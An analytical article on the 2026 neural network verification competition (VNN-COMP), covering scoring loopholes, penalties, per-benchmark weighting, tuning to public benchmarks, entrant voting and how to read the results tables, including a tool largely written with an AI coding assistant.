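The program that answers *unsat* to everything without opening the network file would have scored about 477 points on the regular track in 2026, more than SobolBox's 450.8. No tool found a counterexample on nn4sys, VGGNet16, ViT or YOLO (an object-detection benchmark), so the program would get 100 on each. LinearizeNN has one known counterexample in 60 instances, so the program would get 590 − 150 = 440 points out of 600 there, a score of 73.3. MetaRoom, a benchmark on camera movements in indoor scenes, would add 4. On each of the other 18 benchmarks, the program would have a negative total and score 0.

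If the program ran SuperSimple's attack first and answered *unsat* only when the attack failed, it would score about 1,400 points and come fifth without proving anything. This assumes that the best tool on each benchmark found all the counterexamples that any tool found. The program would also collect well over 100 penalties, but most would fall on benchmarks where its total is already negative, so those would not lower its overall score.

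The organisers could close this loophole by counting negative scores, but then one bug could cancel out a tool's points on every other benchmark. Agate's total on safeNLP was −97,530 points, which would be a score of about −903. A bug in the last step of writing counterexamples probably caused most of that.

### Missed bugs and false alarms

The Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP), which tests tools on ordinary programs, deducts 32 points for a false claim that a program is correct and 16 for a false alarm. It awards 2 points for a correct proof and 1 for a correct bug report, so the penalty is 16 times the reward in both cases, close to VNN-COMP's factor of 15. The main effect of the SV-COMP rule is to give proofs, right or wrong, more weight than bug reports.

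There is a good case for VNN-COMP to copy SV-COMP's larger penalty for false proofs. A user can catch an invalid counterexample by running the network, but a false proof may lead them to put a vulnerable network into use. However, the larger penalty helps only if the organisers can detect the error, and most VNN-COMP instances lack the expected verdict that SV-COMP's tasks come with. Applying the rule to the 2026 results would also require separate counts of false proofs and failed counterexamples, and the published totals combine them.

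### What scaling does to the weights

Scaling gives every benchmark the same weight, so a single answer is worth far more on a small or difficult benchmark than on a large, easy one. For example, cersyve, a benchmark on safety certificates for controllers, has 12 instances, while safeNLP has 1,080.

| Benchmark | Best tool's points | Score for one correct answer | Cost of one penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
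| cersyve | 120 | 8.3 | 125 |
| Traffic signs | 360 | 2.8 | 41.7 |
| SoundnessBench | 530 | 1.9 | 28.3 |
| safeNLP | 10,800 | 0.09 | 1.4 |

PyRAT lost 8.3 points for missing one cersyve instance but 3.1 for missing 33 safeNLP instances. nnenum found three counterexamples on cersyve, but a single penalty reduced its score there from 25 to 0. On SoundnessBench, α,β-CROWN gave 59 correct answers and Vibecheck gave 53, but α,β-CROWN scored 440 points to Vibecheck's 530 because of one penalty.

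Because the best tool sets the scale, its result affects every other tool's score. ACT's 200 *unsat* answers on ViT, none of which any tool refuted, earned 2,000 points and reduced α,β-CROWN's score for 123 proofs to 61.5. Without ACT, α,β-CROWN would have scored 100, and Vibecheck 90.2 instead of 55.5. Each refutation would have lowered ACT's total by 160 points (the 10 it had earned plus the penalty), so it would have taken five to bring ACT below α,β-CROWN on this benchmark.

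A third tool's results can change which of two others ranks higher. If NeuralSAT had avoided its safeNLP penalties, it would have beaten PyRAT by 1.1 points. If ACT's ViT result were then also removed, both scores would rise, but PyRAT's would rise more, putting PyRAT ahead by 1.1 points.

### Changes to the rules

The organisers raised the penalty from 100 to 150 points after the 2022 edition. At 100 points, a tool broke even with one penalty in 11 answers. After the change, it needed more correct answers to offset each penalty.

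It is less clear when the time bonus ended. Kaulen and colleagues write that the 2025 competition, unlike earlier ones, awarded none. But in the final traffic-sign results from 2023, α,β-CROWN received 420 points for 42 counterexamples and Marabou 190 for 19, exactly 10 points per counterexample, so no bonus applied there. The 2026 tables still have a "Fastest" column, but it contains only zeros.

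Since 2024, benchmarks have been split into two tracks. Those that at least half of the entrants vote for go into the regular track, and those with fewer votes, but at least one, go into the extended track. The regular track grew from 16 benchmarks in 2025 to 24 in 2026, which raised the maximum score from 1,600 to 2,400, so overall scores from different years are not comparable. Rankings within a year can also depend on scoring details. In 2025, NNV and nnenum swapped fifth and sixth place under the alternative rule for numerical tolerance.

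### The 2026 ranking

The table combines the regular-track score with the separate counts that Ladner and colleagues publish. The track had 3,373 instances.

| Place | Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Solved | Penalties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 0 |
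| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 1,991 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1,776 | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 2,048 | 0 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 1,677 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 | 14 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 1,558 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 1,378 | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 559 | 2 |
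| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 254 | 955 |

Ranking the tools by score or by instances solved gives the same top four in the same order, but the rankings differ below that. Bright solved more instances than NNV and CORA but scored lower than both, partly because 937 of its 2,048 answers were on safeNLP, where each answer adds little to the score.

A tool can also fall in the ranking without getting worse. NeuralSAT came second in 2025 and fourth in 2026, although both reports list the same version of its code. The drop must come from the new competitor, the benchmarks and the stricter rules.

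On the extended track, α,β-CROWN won with the maximum of 600 points, followed by Vibecheck with 574 and PyRAT with 478.

### Vibecheck

Vibecheck's second place is the most surprising result of the year. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, mostly using Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI model wrote most of the code from their instructions. They describe its branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors as "maybe new". Bak published an account of the development in July 2026.

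Wehbe and Bak were also on the team behind nnenum, which has competed for years. It came 11th, with 1,378 instances solved and 58 penalties, whereas Vibecheck solved 3,108 with none. Some of the gap is because nnenum runs on ordinary processors and specialises in ReLU networks. Vibecheck reached the top score on 15 of the 24 regular benchmarks, compared with 21 for α,β-CROWN.

Verification probably suits this way of writing software, because the benchmarks are public, other teams' code and results are available, and a coding assistant can run its tool on thousands of instances and immediately see which answers disagree with the consensus. For the same reason, a high score on those benchmarks is weaker evidence that the tool will do well on new networks.

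### Tuning for known benchmarks

The same caution applies to hand-written tools. In 2026, proposers submitted benchmarks between April and June, and teams submitted their tools by mid-July, so every team could adjust its tool to every network. A new random seed changes the inputs but not the networks, and it can't change much on ACAS Xu, which always checks the same ten properties on the same 45 networks.

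The teams differ in how much they tune their tools. NNV's team chooses the method for each benchmark based on network and input size. Agate's developer only reduced the batch size for large models. The α,β-CROWN team publishes its competition entry separately and advises people to use the main version except to reproduce the competition results. A user who runs a tool with default settings on a new network may therefore see a lower success rate than the tool achieved in the competition.

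Ladner and colleagues list less tuning and scored benchmarks designed to track yearly progress as goals for future editions. Keeping a few networks secret until after the tools are submitted would be a stronger test. The organisers would then have to accept more crashes from unsupported layers, which a new user would also encounter.

### Voting on what counts

The entrants decide which benchmarks belong to the regular track, and their choice probably decided the winner in 2026. An overview table in Ladner and colleagues assigns only 16 benchmarks to the regular track and nine to the extended one, which contradicts the results. The 2025 division had the same counts, so the table probably shows that one. On those 16 benchmarks, Vibecheck scored 1,592.3 points in 2026 and α,β-CROWN scored 1,582.5.

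α,β-CROWN overtakes Vibecheck only through the eight benchmarks that the 2026 regular track adds to these. The traffic-sign benchmark alone contributes 38.9 points to its lead, because it found 14 more counterexamples there. The teams might have spent their time differently if the selection had been different, so this doesn't prove that Vibecheck would have won. But a lead of 65.4 points is clearly too small to establish that one tool is better in general.

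An entrant has an incentive to vote for benchmarks that suit its own tool. The report doesn't include the ballots, which would show whether this happens. Many of the organisers also compete. The VNN-COMP website names Taylor Johnson and Stanley Bak as general chairs. Johnson is on the NNV and n2v teams, Bak is on the Vibecheck and nnenum teams, and six of the 2026 report's nine authors worked on at least one entry. The organisers publish the result files and scoring scripts, so anyone who distrusts the ranking can recalculate it.

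### How to read a results table

1. Check which benchmarks each tool entered, and compare tools on the ones they share. Bright came seventh overall because it entered only 11 of the 24 benchmarks. On those 11, it scored 1,000.5 and PyRAT 995.4, so only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck did better. A tool's absence from a table can mean either that it didn't enter or that it settled nothing.
2. Read proofs and counterexamples separately. NeuralSAT has 53 more proofs than PyRAT, although PyRAT ranks higher, and n2v found more counterexamples than NeuralSAT with fewer than half as many proofs. Three of the six extended benchmarks have no proofs at all. On one of them, monotonic ACAS Xu, five tools score between 94 and 100, which tells a user only that they can find violations.
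3. Look at the penalties before the score. The "Solved" column ignores them, so NeuralSAT has 89.2% solved and a score of 0 on safeNLP, and SuperSimple has 65% solved and a score of 0 on SAT ReLU. Since a score of 0 can hide any number of errors, the points column is more informative.
4. Compare the best tool's answers with the number of instances. A score of 100 means only that no tool did better. On traffic signs, α,β-CROWN got 100 with 36 counterexamples, no proofs and nine instances left open. The counts can also reveal contradictions. An adaptive cruise control benchmark has 50 instances, of which α,β-CROWN proved 34, while Vibecheck found 17 counterexamples. These add up to 51, so the organisers accepted both answers on at least one instance, presumably because the counterexample was valid only within the output tolerance.
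5. Find out how anyone would know that an *unsat* answer is right. On SAT ReLU, the formulas determine the answers. On nn4sys, VGGNet16, ViT and YOLO, which have 484 instances between them, no tool has a single accepted counterexample, so the scores there can't distinguish a sound verifier from a program that always answers *unsat*.
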